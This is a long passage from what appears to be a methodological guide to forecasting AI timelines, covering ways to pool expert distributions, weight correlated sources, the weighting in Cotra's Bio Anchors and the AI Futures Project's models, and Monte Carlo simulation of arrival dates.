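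The formula also assumes that the sources began with no opinion. If they shared a prior, multiplying their final distributions counts it three times, and the forecaster has to divide out the extra copies. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with two experts who begin with a 50% probability for some claim, collect independent evidence and both arrive at 25%. Each expert's evidence multiplies the odds by a third, so together they should arrive at odds of 1 to 9, or 10%. If they had begun at 10% and both risen to 25%, the combined answer would be 50%, even though they would be reporting the same numbers.

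Multiplication fails badly when the sources share data or when their stated errors are too small. If the same estimate appears in three publications, it is counted as three measurements and the combined distribution is far too narrow. The forecaster can at least check whether the stated errors are believable by dividing each source's distance from the common mean by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up. In the example this gives 9 + 0 + 9 = 18. If all three sources measured one value with independent errors of 1 OOM, a total this high would occur about once in 8,000 trials. Either the stated errors are too small or the sources measured different things, so the combined standard deviation of 0.58 OOM is not credible.

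### The random-effects model

Sometimes the sources disagree because the true value really does differ between settings. AI may speed up programmers at one company much more than at another, for instance. Statisticians who combine medical trials often face this situation, and they use the random-effects model:

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

The estimate from source i is yᵢ, the average over all settings is μ, the difference between source i's setting and that average is uᵢ, and the measurement error is eᵢ. The model assumes that the settings resemble random draws from a larger population.

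The three estimates of D have a sample variance of 9 (the squared distances from the mean add up to 18, divided by one less than the number of sources). If they came from different settings, measurement error explains 1 of this and differences between settings explain the other 8. The model then gives several estimates, and it is easy to use the wrong one. The average over all settings is 6, with a standard error of √(9/3), or 1.7 OOM. The estimate for a new setting is also centred on 6, but its variance is 8 for the difference between settings plus 3 for the uncertainty about the average, which gives a standard deviation of √11, or about 3.3 OOM. For a setting that a source has already studied, the model moves that source's estimate slightly towards the average, for example from 3 to 3.3.

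Summaries often report only the average across studies. The error in that average shrinks towards zero as more studies come in, but the spread of plausible values for a new setting never falls below the real variation between settings, which here has a standard deviation of 2.8. Someone estimating coding uplift at an unstudied company needs this wider spread.

The normal approximation also doesn't account for the uncertainty in a variance estimated from only three sources. A common remedy is to use a t distribution, which has heavier tails. With two degrees of freedom, one less than the number of sources, the 90% range for a new setting grows from 0.5–11.5 OOM to roughly −4 to 16. A negative gap would mean that developers had already passed the requirement. The model's other weakness is that AI studies don't sample settings at random. METR's volunteers and Anthropic's staff took part because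 researchers could reach them.

### A uniform range across all sources

The crudest rule uses only the outer limits. The forecaster takes the lowest value that any source considers plausible, a, and the highest, b, and gives every value in between the same density:

p(x) = 1 / (b − a) for x between a and b, and 0 elsewhere

Because D is measured in OOM, this uniform distribution is log-uniform in the number of operations. A uniform distribution over the number of operations itself would instead put about 90% of the probability in the top factor of ten.

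The first source's 5th percentile is 1.4 OOM and the third's 95th percentile is 10.6. A uniform distribution between them has a standard deviation of 2.7 OOM, almost the same as the linear pool, and puts 18% of the probability below 3. This method treats the sources as evidence about the limits but not about the values between them. One extreme source can therefore determine the result, and adding more sources can widen the range but never narrow it, even if they all agree. Applied to the anchors in Cotra's report, which run from 10^24 to 10^52 FLOP, the method would put half of the probability above 10^38, mainly because one anchor is so high. It also gives no probability to values outside the limits, although the first source puts 5% below the range and the third puts 5% above it.

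### How the results compare

| Rule | Standard deviation (OOM) | Middle 90% (OOM) | Probability that D is below 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2.65 | 2.0 to 10.0 | 17% |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.0 | 4.4 to 7.6 | 0.13% |
| Quantile averaging | 1.0 | 4.4 to 7.6 | 0.13% |
| Multiplying densities | 0.58 | 5.1 to 6.9 | 0.00001% |
| Random effects, new setting | 3.3 | 0.5 to 11.5 | 18% |
| Uniform range | 2.7 | 1.8 to 10.2 | 18% |

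The linear pool, the random-effects model and the uniform range all treat disagreement between the sources as uncertainty about D, while the other rules leave it out of the spread. At 1.2 OOM a year, a gap below 3 OOM puts the milestone less than two and a half years away, so someone planning for an early arrival would get a probability of 17% or 0.13% from the same evidence, depending on the rule.

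Much of this difference comes from the narrow ranges in the example. If each source had given a standard deviation of 3 OOM instead of 1, the probability of a gap below 3 would be 23% under the linear pool and 16% under the logarithmic pool. Checking whether the sources' ranges accurately reflect their uncertainty can therefore matter more than choosing between the two pooling rules.

### Yes-or-no forecasts

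Many sources give no distribution for D and only state the probability of an event, such as AGI by 2030. The linear pool is then the average of the probabilities. The logarithmic pool becomes the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁ ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + w₂ ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) + …

The choice matters most when one source is close to 0% or 100%. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of forecasts of 0.1% and 50%. Their logarithmic pool is about 3%, and their average is 25%. If the lower forecast were 0.001%, the logarithmic pool would fall to 0.3%, but the average would still be 25%. Supporters of the logarithmic pool argue that a careful forecaster gives an extreme probability only with strong evidence, and that averaging discards this evidence.

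The geometric mean of odds has a good record on yes-or-no questions. Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared ways of pooling about 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the average and the median. On 899 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, it had a Brier score (the average squared error, so lower is better) of 0.130, compared with 0.138 for the average. Giving more weight to recent forecasts lowered these scores to 0.116 and 0.122, a larger improvement than changing the pooling method.

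*Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that taking the geometric mean of odds can break the rules of probability. Suppose three experts consider events A, B and C, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives each event a probability of about 32.5%, so the total is only about 97%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the probability of A depends on whether anyone asked about B and C.

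The same problem arises with D. Pooling the full distributions logarithmically gave a probability of 0.13% that D is below 3. If a forecaster instead takes only each source's probability that D is below 3 (50%, 0.13% and about one in a billion), the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.011%, which is twelve times lower. The linear pool gives 17% either way.

Very low forecasts can also be careless, and a single careless one can make the geometric mean arbitrarily low. The post adds that the average is correct if one expert is right and the forecaster doesn't know which. A commenter describes a simulation that favours the geometric mean. His simulated experts watched the same evidence but stopped at different times. Those who watched longest tended to give the most extreme forecasts and were also the best informed, so the geometric mean did better. Both arguments are sound, but they apply to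 different kinds of disagreement.

Some forecasters go further and extremize, pushing the pooled probability towards 0% or 100% by raising the odds to a power a > 1. They do this because each expert may know something the others don't. For example, the two experts who went from 50% to 25% on independent evidence have pooled odds of 1 to 3. Squaring these gives 1 to 9, or 10%, which is the right answer. With two experts, a should be 2 if their evidence is fully independent and 1 if they share all of it.

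Satopää and colleagues found that extremizing improved their forecasts, with a best power between about 1.2 and 3.9. On the Metaculus questions, a power of 1.55 lowered the weighted Brier score from 0.116 to 0.111. In both cases the analysts chose the power after seeing the outcomes, which makes an improvement almost certain. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) offer a more principled value, which approaches 1.73 as the number of experts grows, but they derived it for estimates of numerical quantities under a worst-case standard. A power fitted to Metaculus forecasts from before 2020, when they were clearly underconfident, would have been too high for later years, when they were much less so.

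Extremizing is particularly risky for AI timelines. AI forecasters read each other's work and follow the same benchmarks, so their evidence overlaps heavily and the power applied to the pooled odds should be close to 1. Extremizing also moves the pooled probability away from 50%, when it should move it away from the experts' prior. If two experts began at 10% and independent evidence raised both to 25%, the right answer is 50%, but squaring the pooled odds gives 10%. Few people would have given AGI by 2030 a 50% chance before looking at any evidence, and forecasters disagree about what the prior should have been.

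### When a model implies a second distribution

A forecaster may run a distribution for an input through a model and find that the result conflicts with what people believe about the output. In T = D / g, for example, a range for D implies a range for T, but a survey of experts may give a different range for T directly. Poole and Raftery (2000), in *Inference for deterministic simulation models*, proposed a method called Bayesian melding to reconcile the two. It merges the two distributions for the output and then works backwards to the inputs, so that the input and output distributions are consistent with the model.

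Suppose D is 6 OOM with a standard deviation of 1.2, and g is exactly 1.2 OOM a year. The model implies that T is 5 years with a standard deviation of 1. The survey says 8 years with a standard deviation of 2. Melding combines them with a logarithmic pool:

pooled(T) = c × implied(T)^a × direct(T)^(1 − a)

When a is one half, the two distributions have equal weight, and the pool is centred on 5.6 years with a standard deviation of about 1.3. Multiplying by g converts this back to a gap of 6.7 OOM with a standard deviation of 1.5. The survey has therefore raised the estimate of D, even though it included no question about D.

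With several uncertain inputs, many combinations of D and g give the same T, and the forecaster can't simply work backwards. Instead, the computer draws many sets of inputs, calculates T for each, and gives each set a weight of

(direct(T) / implied(T))^(1 − a)

Sets that lead to dates the survey respondents favour gain weight, and the others lose it. If measurements of the inputs or the output are also available, the forecaster multiplies each weight by the likelihood of those measurements. The computer then draws again from the sets in proportion to their weights. In this example, large gaps and slow growth both become more likely. *Combining probability distributions* (2015) extends Poole and Raftery's pooling result to more than two distributions, which helps if there are several surveys.

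Melding assumes that the model is correct and that the two distributions are separate sources of information. If the experts in the survey got their dates from the same model, melding counts that model's inputs twice. Melding is also unsuitable when people distrust the model, as Lifland did when he set his personal median later than the date his parameters produced. It would have attributed the later date to a larger gap or slower growth, even though his view of those inputs hadn't changed.

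### Choosing a rule

The right rule depends on why the sources disagree. If they represent rival hypotheses, only one of which can be true, the forecaster should use the linear pool. Davidson's estimates of 2 OOM from brain size and 5 OOM from language models are of this kind. Averaging their percentiles would give a confident answer near 3.5 OOM, which neither argument supports. Showing the separate humps also helps, because a mean and standard deviation hide them.

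If the sources are noisy readings of one value, such as several estimates of the compute used in a particular training run, multiplying the densities is right as long as the errors are independent and the readings pass the consistency check. When the sources share most of their evidence, the logarithmic pool or quantile averaging is safer, because neither narrows the distribution just because there are more sources. If the true value differs between settings, as coding uplift probably does, the random-effects model is the natural choice, using the spread it predicts for a new setting. A uniform range is a last resort when only the outer limits are believable.

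Collections of estimates often include some that share a hypothesis and some that don't, and the forecaster can combine them in stages. For example, two estimates based on the brain and one based on language models represent two hypotheses, so the forecaster should first merge the two brain estimates and then combine the result with the language model estimate in a linear pool. A linear pool of all three with equal weights would give the brain hypothesis two thirds of the probability simply because more people had written about it.

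In the invented example, the sources differ too much to be independent estimates of one value with the stated errors. Either those errors are much too small, or the sources represent rival hypotheses or different settings. If they represent rival hypotheses or different settings, the chance of a gap below 3 OOM is closer to 17% than to 0.13%. If the errors are too small, the forecaster should widen them before pooling, and the logarithmic pool then also gives a probability well above 0.13%.

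## Weighting sources that rest on different methods or shared evidence

In the invented example above, each of the three sources had a weight of one third. Real sources differ in quality, and some largely repeat others, so a forecaster has to decide how much each should count. Forecasters can weight sources equally, by judgement or by past performance. Timeline forecasters nearly always use judgement, mainly because they have few past results to go on.

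Economists have often found that a plain average of forecasts does as well as a carefully weighted one. They call this the forecast combination puzzle, which the review *Forecast combinations* discusses. The usual explanation is that forecasters have to estimate the better weights from a limited number of past errors, and the noise in those estimates reduces accuracy more than the weighting improves it. The weakness of equal weighting, as with the two brain-based estimates, is that an idea gains weight just by appearing in several versions.

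A forecaster who sets weights by judgement can divide a single share among those versions. In a linear pool, each weight is the probability that the source's hypothesis is right, so the forecaster should reserve some weight for the possibility that every source is wrong. The main danger is that the forecaster usually knows what date each source implies and may give more weight to sources whose dates seem sensible. The pool then partly repeats the forecaster's prior view. Setting the weights before looking at the dates helps, but less so for well-known reports whose conclusions the forecaster already knows.

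### Cooke's classical model

Weighting sources by past performance would remove much of this discretion. The best-known method for doing this is Roger Cooke's classical model.

The analyst first writes seed questions, usually ten or more, from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them. Each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for every seed question and for the questions the study is meant to answer.

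The calibration score measures how well those percentiles fit the true answers. They divide the possible answers into four bins, and a calibrated expert's bins contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If p₁ to p₄ are these expected shares and s₁ to s₄ are the shares observed over N seed questions, the mismatch is

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁ / p₁) + … + s₄ ln(s₄ / p₄)

where an empty bin contributes zero. For a calibrated expert and independent questions, 2N × I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as this one.

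Suppose Anna and Ben each answer ten seed questions. Anna's four bins contain 1, 4, 5 and 0 of the true answers, which gives her a mismatch of 0.075 and a calibration score of 0.68. Ben's ranges are too narrow, and his bins contain 3, 2, 2 and 3 of the true answers. His mismatch is 0.75 and his score is only 0.002.

The information score rewards narrow distributions. For each question, the analyst takes a background range slightly wider than the span of all the experts' answers, on a logarithmic scale if the quantity varies by large factors. If b₁ to b₄ are the shares of that range that lie in the expert's four bins, the score for the question is

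p₁ ln(p₁ / b₁) + … + p₄ ln(p₄ / b₄)

and the analyst averages it over the questions. An expert who spreads probability evenly over the whole range scores zero. Suppose the range covers 10 OOM and both experts put their medians in the middle. Anna's 90% range covers 4 OOM, which scores 0.55, and Ben's covers 2 OOM, which scores 1.15.

Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, and the analyst can exclude anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off. Ben's information score is twice Anna's, but his calibration score is hundreds of times lower, so Anna gets more than 99% of the weight even without a cut-off. The analyst then combines the experts' distributions in a linear pool.

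Performance weighting may reward experts who were merely lucky on the seed questions. Colson and Cooke tested for this in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), using 33 professional studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them, but this is weak evidence because the same questions were used to set the weights and score the results. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and scored the results on the rest, performance weights still beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. The performance-weighted distributions were narrower and about twice as informative, but their calibration scores were about a quarter lower, so their advantage depends on a score that multiplies informativeness by calibration. In an earlier check that left out one seed question at a time, Robert Clemen found no clear advantage over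 equal weights.

Good seed questions are hard to find for AI timelines. Nobody knows the true value of a quantity like the effective compute needed for AGI. Questions about next year's training compute, benchmark scores or company revenue do resolve, but they mainly test how well someone forecasts g over a short period, so a good score is weak evidence that their estimate of D is right. Forecasters who follow the field also know most past values, so the analyst has to wait for new ones. These tend to surprise everyone in the same direction, because one strong AI model raises scores on many benchmarks at once. Ten questions about a single year may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones, but Cooke's calibration test assumes that all ten are independent.

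Cooke scores people, but timeline forecasters often need to weight methods. An argument from evolution, for example, gives no forecast of next year's benchmarks, so an analyst can't score it.

### Counting shared evidence

Whichever method sets the weights, the forecaster also has to allow for overlap. Suppose n sources estimate the same value, their errors all have variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their average is

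σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the errors were independent, it would be σ² / n. The number of independent sources that would give an equally accurate average is therefore

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five sources with a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.5 independent sources (5 / 3.4). Their average has a standard deviation 18% lower than that of a single source, while five independent sources would lower it by 55%. Adding more sources with the same correlation hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which here is about 1.7.

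The correlation r is between the sources' errors, so a forecaster can't calculate it from the published estimates without knowing the true value. Two sources can give very different estimates and still share a large error. A forecaster can make an informed guess at r by treating each source's error as the sum of a shared part and an independent part. If shared data and assumptions account for half of the variance in each source's error, r is 0.5.

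Correlation also changes the best weights. Suppose two of three equally accurate sources have errors with a correlation of 0.9, and the third is independent of both. The weighted average is most accurate when the two correlated sources get about a quarter of the weight each and the third gets about half, because the correlated sources together provide little more information than one source.

These formulas apply to averages of noisy readings, not to linear pools.

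### How Cotra weighted her biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), or Bio Anchors, is the best-known attempt to weight rival methods by judgement. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to use the methods of 2020 to train transformative AI (AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did). She considered six hypotheses, each with its own comparison to biology. Epoch AI summarises them in a guide to the report.

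| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation done by a human brain from birth to age 32 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a network somewhat larger than the brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | A network with similar computing power, but about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As for the short horizon, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
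| Neural network, long horizon | As for the short horizon, with feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation done by animal brains since the first neurons | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than the evolution anchor | 10% |

For the neural network anchors, Cotra used the formula

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the AI performs per second of its own experience. H, the horizon, is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the AI improved it. The rest of the formula, K × P^α, is the number of such trials needed, which grows with the number of parameters P (the values the network learns in training). Cotra centred F on 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and P on about 3 × 10^14, with α near 0.8. She thought H could be anything from one second to several years, which alone changes the result by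 more than 7 orders of magnitude, so the medians of the neural network anchors run from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

Epoch AI notes that the full range of 10^24 to 10^52 FLOP runs from the low end of the lifetime anchor to the high end of the evolution anchor. The lower figure matches the total for a brain that performs 10^15 operations a second for 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds.

Cotra set her weights by starting with the anchor that requires the most compute and working down. She thought it 90% likely that the evolution anchor's compute or less would be enough, and 80% likely that the long-horizon anchor's compute or less would be. That left 10% for the evolution anchor and 10% for needing more compute than any anchor. She gave the three anchors that require the least compute 35% between them and the medium-horizon anchor 30%, because she considered it the most likely. The long-horizon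 anchor got the remaining 15%.

She acknowledged how subjective these numbers were, and could see how someone might put the 80% figure closer to a third. Lowering it to a third while keeping the 90% figure the same would raise the evolution anchor's weight to 57% and move the median from the medium-horizon anchor to the evolution anchor.

Cotra did use evidence to adjust the anchors in one step. She argued that if existing training runs used enough compute for transformative AI, some company would probably have trained it already. She therefore removed all probability below 10^23 FLOP (roughly the compute used to train AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II) and some of the probability between 10^23 and 10^27. The lifetime anchor lost about 30% of its probability, the short-horizon anchor about 10% and the others less than 5%. By Bayes' rule, a hypothesis that loses 30% in this way should keep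 70% of its weight before rescaling. Cotra calls the reduction almost a factor of two, though 30% implies only a factor of 1.4. The lifetime anchor's final weight was only 5%, so this discrepancy had little effect on the forecast.

### Whether the extreme anchors matter

Critics objected that Cotra's average included irrelevant anchors. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says the evolution anchor seemed especially strange because nearly all of the computation it counts happened in nematode worms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method, partly because he didn't trust the anchors.

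This is a serious objection to a linear pool, which makes sense only if each hypothesis has a real chance of being right. If the computation done by worms has nothing to do with the compute needed to train an AI, giving the evolution anchor 10% of the weight widens the distribution without making it more accurate. Cotra had spent less time on this anchor than on any other. She also knew of fairly straightforward ways to improve on natural selection but didn't lower the anchor to allow for them. One reason was that lowering it by several orders of magnitude would have put it below the long-horizon anchor, so its position depends partly on her view of that anchor.

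The evolution anchor has some value as an upper bound. Natural selection produced intelligence through an inefficient search, so a deliberate search might need less compute. Cotra's 90% rests on this kind of argument, which doesn't assume that AI training will resemble evolution.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that the choice of anchors hardly affected the forecast, because the highest and lowest cancel out and keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would give almost the same result. Cotra put 35% of the probability on anchors that require less compute than the medium-horizon anchor and 35% on possibilities that require more. Her median therefore falls near the middle of the medium-horizon anchor, where it would also fall if that anchor were the only one.

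The reply works for the median but not for the spread. If a forecaster removed the lifetime anchor, the evolution anchor and the 10% for "none of these", the median would move only to around the medium-horizon anchor's 25th percentile (treating the anchors as if they didn't overlap). But the chance that transformative AI arrives very late would fall a lot, because Cotra assumed it wouldn't arrive this century if the compute requirement exceeded the evolution anchor. Keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would also remove most of the chance of a very early arrival, which comes from the anchors that require less compute.

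All the anchors except the evolution anchor also depend on Cotra's estimate of the brain's computing power. If that estimate is ten times too low, correcting it raises F by 1 OOM. Because Cotra derived P from F, P also rises by 1 OOM, which adds another 0.8 OOM through the exponent α. The three neural network anchors therefore rise by 1.8 OOM, and the lifetime and genome anchors by 1 OOM. The error affects 80% of the weight in the same direction, so averaging the anchors can't cancel it.

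### Three routes to the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project's model of August 2026 has three methods for setting the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder (AC).

The oldest method extrapolates METR's time horizon. The authors see large weaknesses in it. Perhaps no finite time horizon would be enough for an AC, and people disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate as effective compute grows.

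The second method extrapolates coding uplift minus 1, which is the gain over working without AI. A simple version needs three numbers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months for the gain, and an uplift of 20x for an AC. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months, so the AC would arrive in May 2028. The full model uses the current uplift and its growth rate to estimate how quickly AI takes over coding tasks as effective compute rises, and therefore the level of effective compute at which AI could do all of them.

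The third method uses the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer. The authors model revenue as an exponential function of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. Revenue has so far risen tenfold for every 15 points, and the index is rising by about 15 points a year. The forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first achieved an AC, which implies a score and therefore a level of effective compute. Revenue also depends on profit margins and how much compute a company uses to serve customers. The authors expect revenue growth to slow, and use a median current rate of five- to sevenfold a year instead of tenfold.

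Each author weights the three methods, and the model combines the results in a linear pool. The authors give uplift the most weight because they have a clearer idea of the level an AC would require and think the uplift trend is closer to exponential than the time-horizon trend. According to figures that a reader copied from the AI Futures Project's website, Kokotajlo gives uplift 49.9% of his weight, and the method's median is October 2027. The authors then adjust the model's output by hand. Lifland and colleagues published final medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

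### Whether three agreeing methods justify more confidence

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave "basically the same answer, independently". A linear pool doesn't narrow when its sources agree, so he made his final forecast slightly more confident by hand.

The adjustment should depend on how strongly the methods' errors are correlated. Averaging three independent methods would reduce the standard deviation by 42% compared with using one. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the three are equivalent to about 1.4 independent methods and the reduction is 14%. At a correlation of 0.8, it is only 7%.

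Several things suggest that the correlation is high. Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three methods himself, including a guess in each about the level an AC would require. If he already expected an AC in 2027 or 2028, he could have unintentionally chosen values that fitted that date. The AI Futures Project admits that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs. Lifland did see the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

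The methods also share data and assumptions. Kokotajlo's estimate of uplift growth draws on surveys of Anthropic's staff, and the authors cite Anthropic's revenue when they discuss revenue growth. All three methods rely on the same forecast of effective compute. An error in its current growth rate partly cancels out, because the authors also use that rate to work out how much effective compute each past improvement took. But an error in how that rate will change does not cancel out, so if growth halved next year, all three methods would give later dates.

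The methods' estimates are also suspiciously close, given how wide their ranges are. In the figures the reader copied, the uplift method's 10th percentile is November 2026 and its 90th is May 2031. These dates are about 3 and 57 months from August 2026, and the median is 14 months from it. This is roughly a lognormal distribution in which one standard deviation is a factor of about three. If three methods had independent errors of that size, the longest median wait would typically be about seven times the shortest. The close agreement seems more likely to come from shared error than from the methods being much more accurate than their stated ranges suggest.

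The authors' final medians span more than two years although they use the same three methods. This suggests that an author's general outlook matters more than the choice of method, but the evidence is weak because the final medians include adjustments by hand. The authors' views also respond to the same news. Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all of the authors then came to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced milestone, in 2027.

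As a further check, Kokotajlo mentions that progress has run at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario the project published in 2025, and that continuing at that pace would bring an AC in mid-2027. This adds less than a fourth independent method would, because he helped write the scenario and the project uses coding-related uplift as one of its measures of progress against the scenario.

The three methods are partly independent, however. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that revenue can rise because of wider adoption or new financing even when capabilities don't improve. This makes revenue a poor guide to capability but doesn't affect METR's tests of time horizon. Kokotajlo's slight increase in confidence is therefore reasonable, but it would be unreasonable to narrow the forecast as much as if the three methods were fully independent.

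A better test would have a different forecaster apply each method and choose its inputs without seeing the other results. Agreement would then be stronger evidence, although the forecasters would still have read much of the same research.

### Pooling whole timeline models

Epoch AI applied the same approach to entire timeline models. For the 2023 review that produced the pooled median of 2089, it asked eight of its staff how likely each model's assumptions and methodology were to be essentially accurate, then averaged their normalised weights. Bio Anchors received 50%. A model that treats past AI research as a series of failed attempts and estimates the chance that the next one succeeds received 28%, and a model based on past transformations of the economy received 16%. The remaining two, based on the rate of scientific insights and on simulating a human brain, received 3% each.

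Epoch AI separately weighted five judgement-based forecasts by how likely it thought each forecaster or group was to be well calibrated. Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record, received 40% of the weight. Metaculus received 23%, a later personal forecast by Cotra 17%, the writer Holden Karnofsky 12% and a survey of AI researchers 8%. Epoch AI combined the models with a linear pool because each starts from different assumptions. It combined the judgements with the geometric mean of odds because each forecaster had already considered the evidence as a whole. The judgement-based median was 2045, which is 44 years earlier than the model-based one.

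A linear pool includes possibilities that a single model leaves out. For example, Bio Anchors gave a 47% chance of transformative AI by 2050, while the model of repeated attempts gave 11%. Publishing the individual weights also lets readers see how much the result depends on them. One staff member gave Bio Anchors a weight of 14% and another gave it 83%. Applying each person's weights to the models' published probabilities gives results from 16% to 41% for arrival by 2050. The average weights give 29%, or 27% with the curves that Epoch AI fitted to the models. Using the geometric mean of odds instead of the linear pool lowers the 29% to 24%, so for this date the choice of weights matters more than the choice of pooling rule.

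The weights have limitations too. They add up to 100% across the five models, which leaves nothing for the possibility that all five are wrong, whereas Cotra reserved 10% for "none of these". The brain-simulation model doesn't forecast transformative AI directly, and Epoch AI suggests it might be better to treat the model as an upper bound on the date if other approaches fail.

Some evidence also appears more than once. Bio Anchors has 50% of the weight among the models, and it pools several anchors. Its medium-horizon anchor gets 30% of that pool, or 15% of the weight among the models. Cotra's personal forecast used an updated version of the same model, and staff who trusted Bio Anchors also tended to give her forecast more weight. Karnofsky drew on several of the models in the review. Samotsvety's members had earned their reputation partly on Metaculus.

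Epoch AI therefore had good reason to keep the two groups apart. A forecaster who averaged 2089 and 2045 to get a single date would count Bio Anchors once as a model and again through the people it had influenced. The same problem exists within the judgement-based group, whose five medians all lie between 2039 and 2060. For sources with unequal weights, the effective number is

1 / (r + (1 − r)(w₁² + w₂² + … ))

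With Epoch AI's weights, the five forecasts would be equivalent to 3.8 equally weighted, independent forecasts if their errors were uncorrelated, but to only 1.4 if the correlation between their errors were 0.6.

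## Running uncertain ranges through a model

Pooling and weighting give the forecaster a distribution for each input, and Monte Carlo simulation turns these into a distribution for the date. It runs the model thousands of times on inputs drawn at random from their distributions, so likely combinations occur more often than rare ones. Running the model just twice, on the most and least favourable inputs, ignores how likely each combination is. Suppose the 90% range for the gap D is 2 to 18 OOM and the 90% range for the growth rate g is 0.8 to 1.8 OOM a year. With T = D / g, the smallest gap and the fastest growth give 1.1 years, while the largest gap and the slowest growth give 22.5. Unless something links the two inputs, both combinations are rare, so this range is much too wide to be a 90% range.

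### The procedure

1. Draw a value for every input from its distribution.
2. Make the draws respect any dependence between inputs. If a large gap tends to go with fast growth, the draws should show the same tendency. When each source has estimated several inputs, the simplest way to do this is to take all the values in a draw from one source.
3. Run the model on those values and record the result next to them.
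4. Repeat this several thousand times, then discard the runs that contradict known facts.
5. Sort the results that remain. The middle one is the median, the results 5% from each end give the 90% range, and the share of runs that reach the milestone by a given year is the probability of reaching it by then.

The forecaster should discard a run only if its result is impossible, such as a negative gap. A run that doesn't reach the milestone this century may be surprising, but it is possible and has to stay in the count as "later than 2100". If the forecaster has to discard a large share of the runs, then probably either the input ranges are wrong or the draws leave out a dependence between inputs.

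More runs reduce the simulation's random error but do not improve the inputs. In the example below, 10,000 runs would typically place the 95th percentile within about 2% of its exact value, but nobody knows D nearly that precisely.

### A worked example

Let D be lognormal with a median of 6 OOM and a 90% range of 2 to 18, a factor of 3 either way. Because D is in OOM, this range spans 16 orders of magnitude of compute. Let g be lognormal with a median of 1.2 OOM a year and a 90% range of 0.8 to 1.8, a factor of 1.5 either way. The standard deviation of ln D is ln 3 / 1.645, or 0.668, and that of ln g is ln 1.5 / 1.645, or 0.246.

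For each run, the computer draws two independent numbers, z₁ and z₂, from a standard normal distribution and calculates

ln D = ln 6 + 0.668 z₁

ln g = ln 1.2 + 0.246 (ρ z₁ + √(1 − ρ²) z₂)

where ρ is the correlation between ln D and ln g. Suppose z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −0.5. The gap is then 11.7 OOM. If ρ is zero, growth is 1.06 OOM a year and the wait is 11 years. If ρ is 0.8, the large gap pulls growth up to 1.36 and the wait falls to 8.6 years.

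This model is simple enough to check without a computer, because dividing D by g means subtracting their logarithms:

variance of ln T = 0.668² + 0.246² − 2ρ × 0.668 × 0.246

| Correlation between ln D and ln g | Median (years) | 90% range (years) | Chance of less than 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | 5 | 2.2 to 11 | 8% |
| 0 | 5 | 1.5 to 16 | 17% |
| −0.8 | 5 | 1.2 to 21 | 21% |

The median wait is 5 years in every row, so a forecaster who reports only the median will miss the effect of the correlation. But the chance of an early arrival more than doubles from the first row to the last. The average wait is longer than the median in every row (6.4 years for independent inputs) because the long waits are further from 5 years than the short ones.

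Suppose the ranges in this example are two years old and nobody has reached the milestone. The forecaster discards the roughly 10% of independent runs that had it arriving within those two years, which moves the median from 5 to about 5.5 years after the original date.

### Why the gap and the growth rate go together

The correlation of +0.8 is only an illustration, but there is good reason to expect a positive correlation when both inputs use the same measure of effective compute. Forecasters often estimate the remaining gap from past progress. Suppose a forecaster judges that the milestone requires 1.25 times as much improvement as AI made in the last four years. If effective compute grew by 1.2 OOM a year, including 0.5 OOM from algorithms, it grew by 4.8 OOM over those four years. The remaining gap is then 6 OOM, which would take 5 years to close at the same growth rate.

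If algorithms really contributed 0.9 OOM a year, then growth (g) was 1.6 OOM a year, the past four years covered 6.4 OOM, and the gap (D) is 8 OOM. The wait is still 5 years, because the forecaster's error about algorithms changed D and g in the same proportion and cancelled out. Drawing D and g independently would treat that error as uncertainty about the date.

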